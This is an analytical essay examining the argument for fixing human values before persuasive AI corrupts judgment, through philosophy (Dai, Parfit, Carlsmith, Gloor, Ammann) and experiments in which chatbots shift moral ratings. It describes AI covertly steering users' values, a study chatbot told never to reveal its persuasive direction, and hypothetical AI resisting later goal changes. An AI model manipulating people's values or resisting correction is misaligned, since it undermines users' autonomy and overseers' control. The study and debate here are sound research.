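# The argument for fixing human values before persuasive AI can corrupt human judgment

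## The argument and its premises

AI systems that converse with people can change what those people believe and, to some degree, what they care about. According to one argument in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI from doing serious harm, these systems may alter human values as they improve, in ways that people neither notice nor manage to undo. Human judgment today has plenty of faults, but AI has not yet altered it in this way. The argument's drastic conclusion is that humanity should work out what it values soon and bind itself to the answer, while the people doing the work can still trust their own minds.

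Persuasive AI, in this argument, means AI that can change people's beliefs or values through conversation or media, whether or not anyone intends it to. Examples include a political campaign's message-writing software and a companion app designed only to be pleasant. The proposed remedy is early commitment, which means fixing some values, or a procedure for revising them, before persuasive AI matures, so that later opinion cannot easily change them. A mild case is a constitution with clauses that no majority may amend. An extreme case is an AI system that runs much of the world, pursues goals its builders chose once, and resists every later attempt to change them. Commitment makes sense only during the window, the period in which people could still settle their values using judgment that persuasive AI has not compromised.

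This version of the argument is a reconstruction from papers, essays and online debates, since no single text contains all its parts. It has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Compromised judgment differs from judgment that has merely changed.
2. Persuasive AI will change people's values widely.
3. People can settle their values before it does.
4. The damage to their judgment would be permanent.
5. People could not detect the damage.
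6. Fixing present values is better than running the risk.

Therefore humanity should fix its values now.

People change their minds about right and wrong all the time, often for the better, and a change is not bad just because an AI caused it. Judgment about values is compromised only if some influence has altered it so that its conclusions deserve less trust, and anyone who claims this has happened must be able to state the standard they are using. *New circumstances, new values?*, a short early piece from Stuart Armstrong's series on controlling AI, shows how hard this line is to draw. Almost everyone accepts a pleasant ten-minute talk with someone who disagrees with them, and most people object to brainwashing. These views don't conflict at present, because no human can rewrite most other people's goals in ten minutes. An AI might be able to, and then the pleasant talk would also be brainwashing.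 Asking people in advance what they permit does not settle such a case, because they consent easily to conversation based on what it has been able to do so far.

Premise 2 is a forecast, but it is no longer purely speculative. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports such changes on a small scale. The argument needs more than the premise literally states. Widespread change would be harmless if it were all ordinary, so the premise has to mean that a good part of the change will compromise people's judgment.

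### What the conclusion needs

The conclusion depends on each of premises 1, 2, 3 and 6. Without the distinction in premise 1, there would be only new opinions and no damage to prevent. Without widespread influence, there would be no special urgency. If people cannot settle their values in time, because the window has already closed or will close before they finish, a commitment now would preserve judgment that is already compromised or incomplete. Premise 6 is needed to get from the danger to the recommendation, since someone could accept the other five and still think present values are so flawed that committing to them now would be the worse choice.

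Permanence and undetectability (premises 4 and 5) support the argument by giving reasons to think waiting is risky. If people could notice the damage and reverse it, they would do better to wait, learn more and repair what went wrong. But the conclusion does not require the damage to be undetectable if it lasts for some other reason. Addiction, for example, often persists even though the addict knows about it. The conclusion does not even require lasting damage to anyone's mind, provided that compromised people make an irreversible decision before they recover.

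The argument also faces a problem if nobody can tell compromised judgment from sound judgment, because nobody can then be sure that the judgment people would use to fix values now is sound. This makes it hard to establish that there is still time to fix values before human judgment is corrupted.

Several weaker recommendations draw on the same worry and need less.

| Recommendation | What it asks of people | Premises it needs |
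|---|---|---|
| Fix values now | Bind later generations to present values | 1, 2, 3 and 6, plus permanent damage or an irreversible decision |
| Fix a procedure | Commit to a way of revising values and leave the values open | The same, but premise 6 need only favor the procedure |
| Hurry | Put more effort into moral questions during the window, without committing | 1, 2 and 3 |
| Keep records | Write down what people value today, and why, for later comparison | 1 and 2, with premise 4 at least partly false |
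| Be careful | Test or restrict persuasive systems | 1 and 2 |

Record-keeping depends on premise 4 being partly false, because people who have lost any wish to return to their old values have little use for a record of them. Someone who accepts only premises 1 and 2 has good reason to be careful, but not yet to commit to fixed values. Another cautious approach is to protect deliberation, the thinking and talking by which people work out what to value. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has proposed a plan for doing this.

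### Wei Dai's two problems

In 2018, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI and philosophy, gave the clearest early statement of the danger behind premise 2. Dai described two problems and said AI safety researchers had neglected them.

One premise is that helpful AI may corrupt human values by accident. Researchers call an AI aligned when it tries to do what its users want, but this gives no protection if serving people's wants changes those wants. Such an AI could give people so much power, or put them in such strange circumstances, that their moral development fails to keep pace and applying their old values gives nearly random answers. It could devise pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, as video games and social media already do to a lesser degree. When asked, it could also produce, with no intent to deceive, a moral argument that is wrong but extremely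 convincing. Dai granted that new technology would cause some of these problems without AI, but worried that AI would speed up the inventions more than it sped up people's understanding of how to handle them.

Dai reached these cases through a comparison with machine learning. An image classifier that does well on ordinary photographs can fail badly on an adversarial example, an input that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, to make the system get it wrong. Classifiers also tend to fail on inputs that differ from their training data. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be free of similar faults. An AI that searches for whatever a person most wants, among options nobody has ever faced, may unintentionally be searching for adversarial examples, since the most appealing option may appeal only because the person's judgment fails there. Dai went further, suggesting that human judgment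 might be sensible only within a small region of possible situations, with bad judgment all around it.

Other researchers doubted that the comparison with classifiers goes so far. They argued that people can stop and reason explicitly, and that explicit reasoning has coped with conditions very unlike those in which humans evolved, whereas a classifier's adversarial examples typically closely resemble inputs it handles well. Dai answered that intuition and reasoning check each other but can both err in the same direction, and that cults and Nazism may be cases where ordinary human skill was enough to exploit this weakness. The comparison is a fair reason for suspicion, but only evidence about actual people can show how large the weakness is.

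The other problem is deliberate corruption. Dai expected a world of many AI systems, some serving rival owners and some serving nobody. Each owner would gain by using AI to shift other people's values in a convenient direction, even where the others lose more than the owner gains. Dai thought attack would be easier than defense. Training a system requires some measure of success, and a manipulator can check whether the target now professes the desired values or has begun to act in ways that benefit the manipulator. A defender wants a system that stops manipulation and lets useful argument through, but it is unclear how to score that because it is unclear how to tell the two apart. The crude defense is to cut off all outside contact. That would have to include contact with other people, who may be speaking for somebody else's AI, and it would stunt the moral development it was meant to protect.

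The pressure to commit early falls hardest on people who are unsure of their values, though they have the most reason to wait. They want to keep learning from others, so they cannot tell their AI to block every message that might change their minds. People who are certain of a simple creed can do this and, by their own standards, lose nothing.

Christiano, in a debate with Dai some years later, thought defense less hopeless. To choose a manipulative message, an attacker has to predict its effect on the reader. A defender with equally good AI can make the same prediction and then filter the message or attach a warning. This reply is convincing when the reader would plainly regret the effect, as with a false factual claim or a threat. Dai's hard case was a conversation about ethics in which every line looks normal but an AI has chosen each one for where it leads. Christiano answered that over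 many messages the errors would lean suspiciously in one direction, though he conceded that the attacker has seen the alternatives it discarded and the defender has not. Even a defender who could predict perfectly that a reader was about to change their mind would not know from that whether they ought to. How hard defense is therefore depends on premise 1, on whether anyone can say what makes judgment compromised.

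### Value lock-in

Proponents of the argument fear one kind of value lock-in and recommend another. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines global value lock-in as occurring at a given time if two conditions hold. Before that time, powerful actors might end up adopting any of many different values. After it, all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values from outside that set. The lock-in need not last forever, and the term also covers one that lasts millions of years until, say, a meeting with an alien civilization ends it.

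They contrast this with the philosopher Toby Ord's account in *The Precipice* (2020), on which lock-in makes key aspects of a civilization's future almost impossible to change. Ord's definition depends on whether anyone could change course, while theirs depends on whether anyone is likely to. The difference matters for corrupted values because people whose values AI had reshaped might still be able to change course but never want to. They concede that their own definition of lock-in has a weakness, since it puts a rash decision to freeze one person's best guess in the same class as a thoughtful society that has reflected so long that it is unlikely to change its mind. Supporters of early commitment would need to show that their proposal is closer to the thoughtful society.

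By this definition, the argument recommends one lock-in as protection against another. Some stability may be necessary to keep bad values from taking hold permanently, and *AGI and Lock-in* gives basic human rights as an example of something people might want to make last. The paper also describes a middle course, in which an institution resists all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Persuasive AI is a particular problem for this approach because it would influence both voting and reflection.

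The argument also has a problem with timing. The tool that could make a commitment last for millions of years is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the authors define as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. Writing preserves too little to do this. For example, nobody can now find out what the people who wrote the Bible would have thought about a dilemma raised by modern technology. AGI could store whole minds, or artificial minds that understand a set of values in detail, copy them almost without error, and consult them on each new case. But AI that capable would presumably be persuasive too. A commitment made before persuasive AI arrives therefore has to rely on weaker tools such as law and custom, and waiting for AGI may mean committing after human judgment has already been corrupted.

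### Moral realism and anti-realism

What the argument has to prove depends partly on whether some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, much as claims about the age of the Earth are. Moral realists hold that some are, and anti-realists deny it.

For a moral realist, compromised judgment can mean judgment that has moved away from the truth or lost its ability to find it. Fixing present values then risks making present mistakes permanent, as would have happened if a society that accepted slavery had fixed its values. Realism also offers some hope to those who would wait. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman allow that if a form of realism is true, institutions that keep doing philosophy might converge on very similar behavior from a wide range of starting points. But realism alone does not guarantee this, because there could be moral truths that people are easily talked out of.

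An anti-realist has no independent truth about values to appeal to and must look for the standard in people themselves, perhaps in their idealized values, meaning what they would value after reflecting with full information under good conditions. Present values may then seem more worth protecting, since there is no such truth to correct them against. For the same reason, it becomes harder to show that AI has corrupted anyone.

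### Who defends the conclusion

No author appears to have defended the conclusion on the basis of all six premises. Dai, who did much to set out the danger, considers the proposed remedy of fixing values another disaster. In the later debate with Christiano, Dai described people losing the ability to reason their way toward philosophical truth, either through AI propaganda or because they are persuaded by AI advisers who lack that ability themselves. Dai also described the opposite failure, in which people frightened by a volatile world lock in what they currently think they value. For example, they might ask their AIs to protect them from drift in their values when they cannot tell drift from progress.

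The nearest thing to an outright defense is a comment in an online discussion of how superintelligent AI might change human values. The commenter recommends locking values in as soon as such AI arrives, and distinguishes terminal values, which people hold for their own sake, from instrumental values, which serve some further end. New facts can correct an instrumental value but can't show a terminal value to be mistaken, the commenter argues, so a change in a terminal value is almost certainly a loss. This is a different argument, and it barely depends on premise 1, because the commenter opposes nearly every change in terminal values, whatever the cause. The commenter would also lock values in at a time when persuasive AI would already be at work. The argument also depends on people being able to sort their values into the two kinds, but hunger looks terminal, and people still pay hundreds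 of dollars a month for drugs such as Ozempic to weaken it for the sake of their health or their looks.

Armstrong came close to this argument from the technical side, with a research agenda discussed in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The plan was for an AI to infer a person's preferences at or around one moment and combine them into a utility function, a rule that scores every outcome. The AI would rely on brief hypothetical questions, because longer questioning can create the preferences it is meant to find. This amounts to a snapshot of values designed to resist manipulation. But Armstrong's aim was to give AI a usable goal, and the agenda leaves room for moral growth as an unsolved problem. He even considers the possibility that an AI might subtly manipulate people into accepting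 the finished result, which someone worried about persuasive AI would be unlikely to welcome.

Open opposition is easier to find. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026), a pseudonymous essay by a visiting scholar at the research group Forethought, argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AIs that weigh moral arguments and sometimes change their priorities as a result. The author would do this only once those AIs are aligned, coherent and well tested, and thinks it much better than locking in current values. This proposal depends on premise 1 as much as the argument it opposes does, because an AI that revises its values in response to argument is safe to follow only if it can tell a sound argument from one that merely persuades.

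## What counts as compromised judgment

When Dai compared human values to an image classifier that fails on strange inputs, a commenter asked what it would mean for values to fail. A classifier that labels a cat as a dog is wrong because the animal is a cat. But if a person's values are the standard for judging everything else, it is hard to see how those values could be wrong.

Dai had no formal answer, only the intuition that some values are more arbitrary than others. Dai thought that a value someone learned as a child, or one with a deep philosophical justification, is more truly theirs than one that appeared because a cosmic ray hit their brain. Preferences people form in utterly unfamiliar situations seemed to Dai more like the value caused by the cosmic ray. The commenter had already doubted this, because every value people hold for its own sake is arbitrary in the sense that no further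 reason supports it. The commenter also expected to feel indifferent between two alien situations rather than choose at random.

Another commenter posed a dilemma. If people can never recognize when their values misfire, the problem has no solution. If they can, their values as a whole already contain the correction and have not really misfired. But this dilemma doesn't account for people losing the ability to recognize a misfire over time. Someone may see clearly today that a drug would take over their life, but no longer see this after a month of taking it. The case for early commitment relies on the possibility that people today can recognize damage that people later will not.

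### The Russian nobleman

The philosopher Derek Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, described a man in this position. A young nineteenth-century Russian, usually called the Russian nobleman, will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife consents to revoke it, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think of the man who asks as only a later self. By middle age his ideals have faded, and he asks her to revoke the document and says he releases her from the promise.

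In Parfit's 1984 retelling of the story, quoted in Simon Beck's *Parfit and the Russians* (1989), the young man speaks of his "corrupted later self". He is applying the argument for early commitment to his own life, and "corrupted" is his version of premise 1. He might defend the word by appealing to moral truth, to his idealized values, to how the change came about, or simply to his own verdict as a young man.

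### Moral truth

Suppose some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks, and one of them is that the peasants should have the land. Then the older man has moved from truth to error, and the young man has a good reason to call him corrupted. Many readers who side with the young man probably assume something like this. We can check by reversing the story. A young heir believes that God made peasants to serve, fears that age will soften him, and makes his wife promise never to let him free them. Few people would think she ought to keep that promise. The two commitments have the same form, so readers must judge them differently because of what they think of the ideals.

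The young heir in the reversed story may be just as confident as the socialist, and present values may contain errors that nobody has noticed. In *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, Dale and Saad discuss arguments that natural selection shaped some human values in a way that discredits them. Selection favored whatever helped our ancestors reproduce, whether or not it was true. If any of these arguments succeeds, people who fixed their present values would be locking in some they ought to drop.

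History suggests that fixing values early can turn out well if people choose the right person to copy. Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays on moral anti-realism, points out in *The “Moral Uncertainty” Rabbit Hole, Fully Excavated* (2022) that in the late eighteenth century Jeremy Bentham favored abolishing slavery, giving women equal rights and legalizing homosexuality. By modern standards, a society that fixed its values then would have done well to choose Bentham's and badly to choose the average opinion of the time. But people at the time disagreed about who was right, and believing that a right answer existed could not settle the disagreement.

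On a moral realist view, people's ability to find and correct moral errors most needs protection. Persuasive AI could weaken that ability even if the beliefs it spread happened to be true. Realism is therefore a better reason to protect moral inquiry than to fix its current conclusions in place.

### Idealized values

An anti-realist can say that the older man's judgment is worse if it is further from what he would value after reflecting well with full information. This answers the commenter's question, because a person's actual values can then be mistaken by a standard that still comes from that person. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *On the limits of idealized values* (2021) gives the example of a man who wants his new puppy to be happy, not knowing that it is an unconscious robot built by aliens. If he knew, he would stop caring about it in this way. By this standard, either version of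 the nobleman could be mistaken. His ideals may have faded because his neighbors lied to him about the peasants, or because he learned something the young man didn't know, such as that moneylenders would own all the land within a year.

Carlsmith was attracted to the view that idealized values determine what a person should value, but came to doubt that they provide an authoritative standard. If a robot were programmed to maximize paperclips, engineers could read the goal, make the robot better informed, and check that the goal had not changed. Humans have no such written goal, only a tangle of wants, habits and principles that idealization is supposed to turn into a coherent set of values. Nobody can require idealization to preserve a person's values, because it is supposed to determine what those values are.

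The fully informed self may also be very strange. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, whose ideal world consists of intricate patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines. This being says that filling the world with happy puppies would be a terrible mistake, but cannot explain why in terms the present Carlsmith could follow. It may have understood something precious or it may have gone mad, and Carlsmith doubts that there is a fact about which of these happened.

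A more ordinary example is closer to what persuasive AI might do. Suppose a novel regularly turns altruists into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors in logic. An altruist who learns this could regard the book as brainwashing, or as a view of life they have not yet appreciated, and after reading it they would take the second view. One possible test, which Carlsmith discussed with Carl Shulman, counts against any method of persuasion that would have worked equally well for whatever conclusion it was used to support. This gives some reason to distrust a chatbot that can lead people to opposite moral conclusions equally easily. But the test would also count against people's love of their hometowns, since most would have loved another town if they had grown up there. It also fails to flag the novel, which changes readers' values because of its particular content.

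Someone has to decide which process of idealization counts, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of choosing. Giving people full information does not settle conflicts among the things they want for their own sake, and the order in which they learn the facts may affect the values they end up with. Relying on the process people now prefer is a problem because many have no settled preference, and some would prefer a process that made a falsehood permanent. Relying on the process they would prefer after idealization is circular, and the test is too easy to pass. If someone brainwashed Carlsmith into caring only about paperclips, he might well come to see the brainwashing as enlightenment. So if AI changes people's values and they later approve of the change, their approval is very weak evidence that it was an improvement.

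The standard still settles some cases. Carlsmith thinks it would be a mistake for him to devote his resources to eating bricks or torturing cats, since no plausible idealized version of him wants that, even if those versions disagree about much else. The standard can likewise give grounds for condemning an AI that changes people's values by lying to them. It gives much less guidance about an AI that changes them with true statements and good stories, the case that most worries people like Dai.

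Carlsmith concludes that people cannot leave the decision to a hypothetical, better-informed self and must partly create their values by choosing them, often now. Later people are just as free to choose without that self's permission, so his view does not support early commitment. It gives the young man good reason to be a socialist today but no special authority over the man he will be at fifty.

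### Under-defined values and early convictions

Gloor reaches a similar position and says more about when people should make up their minds. Gloor calls someone's values under-defined if there is no single correct answer to what they value, even given everything about their beliefs and psychology. For example, a person might become a convinced egalitarian after years of reflection under excellent conditions, but might have become convinced of something else after reading the same books in a different order. Values can be under-defined to different degrees. Stuart Armstrong's essay *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* states a similar thesis in its title. If most people's values are under-defined, there will often be nothing definite for persuasive AI to corrupt, because the AI will be settling an open question.

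Gloor asks readers to imagine excellent conditions for reflection, such as a mansion by a lake with a superintelligent adviser and simulations in which copies of the visitor can try out other lives. Even there, the visitor would have to make many decisions that could affect their conclusions, such as whether to bring friends, whether to enhance their own mind, and when to stop. Some arguments might also succeed by exploiting quirks of the mind. Gloor imagines a candy so delicious that people would give up all their other values to eat more of it, which might feel to them like being won over to a morality centered on candy. Gloor argues that if people are competent to make these decisions about how to reflect, they may already be competent to form some moral convictions.

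Gloor lists good and bad reasons for forming convictions early and for leaving the matter to later reflection.

| | Good reasons | Bad reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Forming some convictions early | You can't help it, and you understand the alternatives well. Or you doubt you could resist unwanted drift while reflecting, and your present views matter too much to risk. | You think anti-realism means you can't be wrong about your values. Or you think a rational person must have a complete set of preferences. |
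| Leaving most of it to later reflection | You have tried to form a view and are still unsure. Or you suspect that your present picture of the options is incomplete or confused. | You have never practiced forming views of your own. Or you trust your intuitions less just because others disagree, or assume without much thought that nothing matters unless realism is true. |

The fear of unwanted drift is the best support in Gloor's essay for early commitment, and is nearly the same argument made about one person. But it applies to people who already have convictions and know the alternatives. Humanity as a whole has no agreed convictions of this kind, and on many questions it is like a person who has tried to form convictions and is still unsure.

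Gloor also uses "conviction" to mean something milder than early commitment requires, since a person can have a conviction without binding anyone, including themselves. One reader objected that a moral view could be kept safe from every later argument only by hard-coding it or avoiding arguments against it, which seemed dangerous. Gloor answered that a conviction is little more than a view someone is very confident they will keep, and that people should stay open to changing their convictions through a process they endorse. Gloor thought some people could reasonably decide now how far to live for others, but agreed that questions about consciousness should wait.

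The essay does give anti-realists a reason to favor the values they already have. Gloor argues that people with firm moral convictions would lose something that matters to them if they gave those convictions up in the hope of finding a moral truth that may not exist. He is answering the argument that people who are unsure about realism should keep an open mind, since they might discover the moral truth if there is one and would lose nothing if there isn't. His reply is that what makes a moral view worth living by, such as the good it does for others, is the same whether or not every careful thinker would come to share it. This reason doesn't apply to people without convictions, and it gives later people with different convictions equally good grounds for keeping theirs.

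### A legitimate process of change

Judging the process instead of the result avoids some of these difficulties. Nora Ammann's essay series *The Value Change Problem* (2023) calls a change of values legitimate or illegitimate according to how it came about, much as an election can be legitimate whoever wins. Ammann compares people who come to love jazz. One suspects he is missing something, goes to concerts for several weeks, and gradually comes to enjoy the music. Another, Elsa, joins a jazz-worshipping cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure on its members. Most people would object only to what happened to Elsa. Ammann suggests that the difference lies in how far the person directed the change and whether they could have slowed, stopped or redirected it.

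This standard lets an anti-realist say that AI has compromised someone's judgment without claiming that their new values are worse. By this standard, the nobleman has no complaint if his views changed over years of reading and running the estate, but he can call the change corruption if his relatives hired flatterers to work on him until he could no longer take his old ideals seriously. Some values people hold today would fail the same test, such as national pride that rulers stirred up for their own purposes.

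The standard is least clear about the kind of influence persuasive AI is likely to have. Ammann's third jazz lover, Finley, becomes obsessed after a recommendation algorithm offers a stream of jazz videos. Nobody forces Finley to watch, but Finley did not set out to love jazz, and the company designed the algorithm largely to make money. Ammann judges the case only partly legitimate. A conversation with a chatbot is similar. People can leave whenever they like, but a skillful persuader may keep them from wanting to, so the ability to stop has to mean more in such cases than being able to end the conversation.

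A commenter objected that people sometimes have good reason to begin a change they cannot stop, as when it would be dangerous to turn back halfway across a hanging bridge. Ammann acknowledged that the objection had merit and that requiring legitimacy has a drawback, because it would rule out pressing a button that instantly made everyone in the world peaceful. Ammann still thought that giving up the requirement risked much worse outcomes.

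On this account, preventing legitimate change can also be a harm. Ammann borrows John Stuart Mill's argument that people should protect their freedom to change their minds because they have often been wrong about what is valuable. Ammann also draws on the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen to describe a danger in writing values down, which is that explicit measures draw attention to what they capture and away from everything else. Schools that judge students by their grades, for instance, may stop noticing curiosity or wisdom. A society that wrote out its values to fix them in place could leave something out and gradually lose the ability to see that it was missing. So although legitimacy gives the most usable account of corruption, it counts against most plans for fixing values and supports protecting the ways people can change them freely.

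### The verdict of the present self

The young Russian's own defense is more direct. He regards his ideals as essential to him, so a man without them is in some sense somebody else. Parfit thought this could be a reasonable way to talk. He favored a view of personal identity in which psychological connections, such as memories, intentions and traits of character, join a person to their past. These connections can be stronger or weaker, and after a great enough change it may be more accurate to speak of successive selves, as historians speak of Medieval and Post-Imperial England. The wife made her promise to a self who no longer exists, so nobody can release her from it.

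Parfit distinguished this from clouded judgment. If a friend makes you promise never to give them cigarettes and later begs for one, you can refuse because addiction is distorting their judgment. In Parfit's story, however, the wife does not think her husband's judgment is impaired. The story therefore offers a replacement for premise 1, on which the young man may bind the older one because the two are different enough, even if the older man's judgment is sound. It does not show how someone might bind a later self whose judgment is compromised.

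That replacement has problems. Beck points out that Parfit also holds that one self cannot bind another by a promise. If the older man is a different self, the young man has given away somebody else's inheritance. The older man also keeps most of his memories and character when he loses his socialism, so he should keep some right to release his wife from her promise. His wife has also changed over what Beck takes to be about twenty years, so it is unclear whether she is still bound. Any institution meant to guard a society's values would face the same difficulty, because its members would change along with everyone else.

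The difficulty is worse for humanity, whose later generations really will be different people. Parfit observes that most of us don't think our children are bound by our commitments. To justify early commitment on these grounds, its supporters would need to explain why this case is an exception. They could show that later people's judgment will be compromised, but then they are relying on premise 1 again.

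The young man could stop talking about different selves and say only that the change is bad by his present values. He could still accept some changes. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines hypnosis that would cure him of laziness, a fear of flying and an addiction to nicotine, and says he would welcome it although it would weaken his connection to his future self. Parfit would regret losing his strongest aims, because having an aim partly consists in wanting it achieved. This gives an anti-realist a real reason to favor his present values. But the older man has the same kind of reason to favor his own, and may look back on the young socialist as a naive boy who nearly ruined him. If each generation's values count only by that generation's own standards, each has a motive to bind the next generation, which has no reason to accept being bound.

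The young man would do better to decide in advance which ways of changing his mind he would accept, and leave the result open. He could tell his wife to revoke the document if he has learned that the gift would hurt the peasants, and to refuse if he has merely grown fond of the income. He could then fairly call a change corruption if it came about in a way he had already ruled out, for reasons he could explain to someone who didn't share his politics. Supporters of early commitment can likewise object to AI influence that relies on deception, dependence, or wearing people down, without claiming that present values are correct. An experiment that finds a shift in people's moral judgments does not by itself show that the shift came about in one of these ways.

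The approach works less well for kinds of influence that nobody has encountered, such as Armstrong's ten-minute talk. It is also hard for the wife to apply, because she has to decide whether her husband has learned something or only grown comfortable, and he may sincerely believe he has learned something either way.

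## How much AI conversation changes moral judgments and values

According to Premise 2, persuasive AI will change people's values widely. Several experiments bear on this, but they variously measure verdicts on single cases, attitudes toward practices, and priorities among values. For example, someone may think a particular teacher was wrong to hit a pupil for falling asleep (a verdict), oppose physical punishment in schools (an attitude), and care more about kindness than obedience in most of what they do (a priority). Learning in a conversation that the teacher had warned the pupil many times could change the verdict without changing the attitude or the priority. Most of the evidence is about verdicts, but the argument for early commitment is mostly about priorities, because these guide people in cases they have never discussed with anyone.

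### Verdicts on single cases

People change their verdicts on hard moral cases quite easily. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) tested 56 students and 74 people aged 65 or over on two versions of the trolley problem, in which killing one person would save five from a runaway trolley. The killing requires pulling a switch in one version and pushing a man off a footbridge in the other. Participants gave a verdict on a six-point scale, watched a video of ChatGPT writing an argument for the opposite view, read that argument aloud, and answered again. About 32% changed sides on the switch version and 37% on the footbridge version.

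These figures probably overstate the chatbot's effect. The experiment had no group that answered twice without hearing a counterargument, and no group that heard one from a human. A single step from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate" counted as changing sides. People who had found a case difficult were more likely to reverse their verdict on it, so some who reversed may have held only a weak opinion at first.

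The argument behind an AI's moral advice may matter less than one would expect. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment from May 2023 in which people read ChatGPT's advice on the footbridge case. Some saw the advice with its supporting argument, and others saw it after the researchers had cut the argument. Both versions influenced people's judgments.

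Human advisers can have the same effect. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, had 62 American military cadets work for three months with either a humanoid robot or a human adviser. The cadets then faced a war dilemma with five options that traded soldiers' lives against civilians' lives. When the adviser recommended minimizing total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. When the adviser then recommended protecting civilians instead, 28 of these 30 cadets changed their answer again, and about half of the 30 returned to their original answer. Even after three months of working together, the adviser's first recommendation had little influence once the cadets heard the opposing one.

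### Shifts that lasted two weeks

Teng and colleagues tested whether such changes last. They recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong and showed each one eight fairly minor wrongs, such as a judge taking a friend's case or a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Participants had 13 seconds to rate how immoral each act was, from 1 to 9, and then rated how much punishment it deserved. After rating each act, they spent five minutes with a chatbot, speaking aloud and reading its replies, and then rated the act again. For four acts, the chatbot tried to change the participant's rating, and for the other four, a neutral chatbot made small talk about topics like cats and dogs. Two weeks later, 47 participants rated all eight acts once more.

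The persuading chatbot urged leniency if someone had rated an act above 5 and strictness if they had rated it below 5. At exactly 5, it chose at random. It was instructed to steer people through questions and comparisons, and never to say which way it was steering. When urging leniency, for example, it could bring up the pressure the wrongdoer was under, and when urging strictness, the harm they should have foreseen.

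| What the chatbot did | People | Before | Just after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urged leniency | 26 | 7.49 | 7.10 | 6.97 |
| Urged strictness | 26 | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Made small talk | 26 | 5.40 | 5.40 | 5.37 |
| Urged leniency | 47 | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Made small talk | 47 | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The first three rows cover the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed in both directions. The other 21 had rated every discussed act 5 or higher, so they appear only in the last two rows.

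Harsh ratings fell by about half a point or less right after the conversation, and mild ratings rose by about a point and a quarter. The average did not cross the midpoint in either case. Teng and colleagues say the effect grew stronger over the two weeks, but the ratings stayed roughly the same after the conversation, and the differences between the second and third ratings were not statistically significant.

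The design has a problem because the chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, the same directions they would tend to move without any persuasion. A rating made in 13 seconds is partly accidental. A person's highest ratings will tend to fall when researchers ask again, since some were high only by chance, and the lowest will tend to rise for the same reason. This effect, called regression to the mean, would look just like successful persuasion here. The steady average in the small-talk condition does not rule it out, because that average mixes high and low ratings, and falls in the high ones could cancel rises in the low ones.

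In their supplement, Teng and colleagues reply by splitting the small-talk ratings into those that began above 5 and those that began below. Neither group changed significantly over the five minutes, while the ratings that the chatbot tried to change did. This is fair evidence that the conversations caused the immediate shift. Part of the effect may have come from thinking about the act for longer, since nobody discussed an act with a chatbot that wasn't trying to change their rating.

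The reply is weaker for the lasting effect. Over the next two weeks, the small-talk ratings that began above 5 also fell significantly, which the authors attribute to regression to the mean. The ratings that the chatbot had already lowered stayed about the same, which the authors take as a sign that the persuasion lasted. But the same pattern would appear if the chatbot had only hastened a fall that was coming anyway, and both sets of ratings had ended up equally far below where they began. Testing this would require comparing the first rating with the last in both conditions, but the supplement compares only the first with the second and the second with the third. The lasting effect of urging leniency is therefore probably smaller than the 0.67-point drop among the 47 people, by an unknown amount. Regression is less likely to explain all of the larger rise toward strictness, although low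 ratings in the small-talk condition also drifted upward.

The change also barely extended to how much punishment people wanted. When the chatbot urged leniency, they did not want significantly less, and when it urged strictness, they wanted significantly more only at the two-week follow-up. Teng and colleagues note that they had instructed the chatbot to target ratings of immorality, but a person whose values had changed would presumably see punishment differently too.

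They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence. Their evidence is that participants rated the two chatbots about equally likable and convincing. They did not ask participants whether the chatbot had been trying to change their minds.

### Choosing the direction at random

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, avoided the regression problem by randomly assigning each person to one of two chatbots designed to push them in different directions. Regression to the mean should affect both groups alike, so it can't explain a gap that opens between them. Both chatbots were versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o. One reasoned as a deontologist, who judges acts by moral rules, and the other as a utilitarian, who judges them by their effect on overall well-being. In the first experiment, 124 people judged 20 dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed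 the same dilemmas with their assigned chatbot and judged them again, and two weeks after that they judged them alone again.

The experiment gave each person two scores based on their answers to twenty dilemmas, using a method that Conway and Gawronski developed. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the best overall result, so the utilitarian and deontological outlooks disagree about it. In the other ten, the harm does too little good to be worth it, and both outlooks reject it. In the method's standard form, the utilitarian score *U* is the share of harmful acts a person rejects when the outlooks agree, minus the share they reject when the outlooks disagree. The deontological score is that second share divided by 1 − *U*. Someone who rejects nine of the ten acts when the outlooks agree and four of the ten when they disagree has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 and a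 deontological score of 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8. The scores are separate, so a person can be high on both.

Lyu and colleagues report rescaled scores, with a standard deviation between people of roughly one point. Among people who talked to the deontological chatbot, the average deontological score rose from −0.23 to 0.60 and had fallen to 0.37 two weeks later. Among those who talked to the utilitarian chatbot, the average utilitarian score rose from −0.24 to 0.60 and had fallen to 0.44 two weeks later. About 72% of the deontological shift and 81% of the utilitarian shift therefore remained. The other score did not change significantly in either group.

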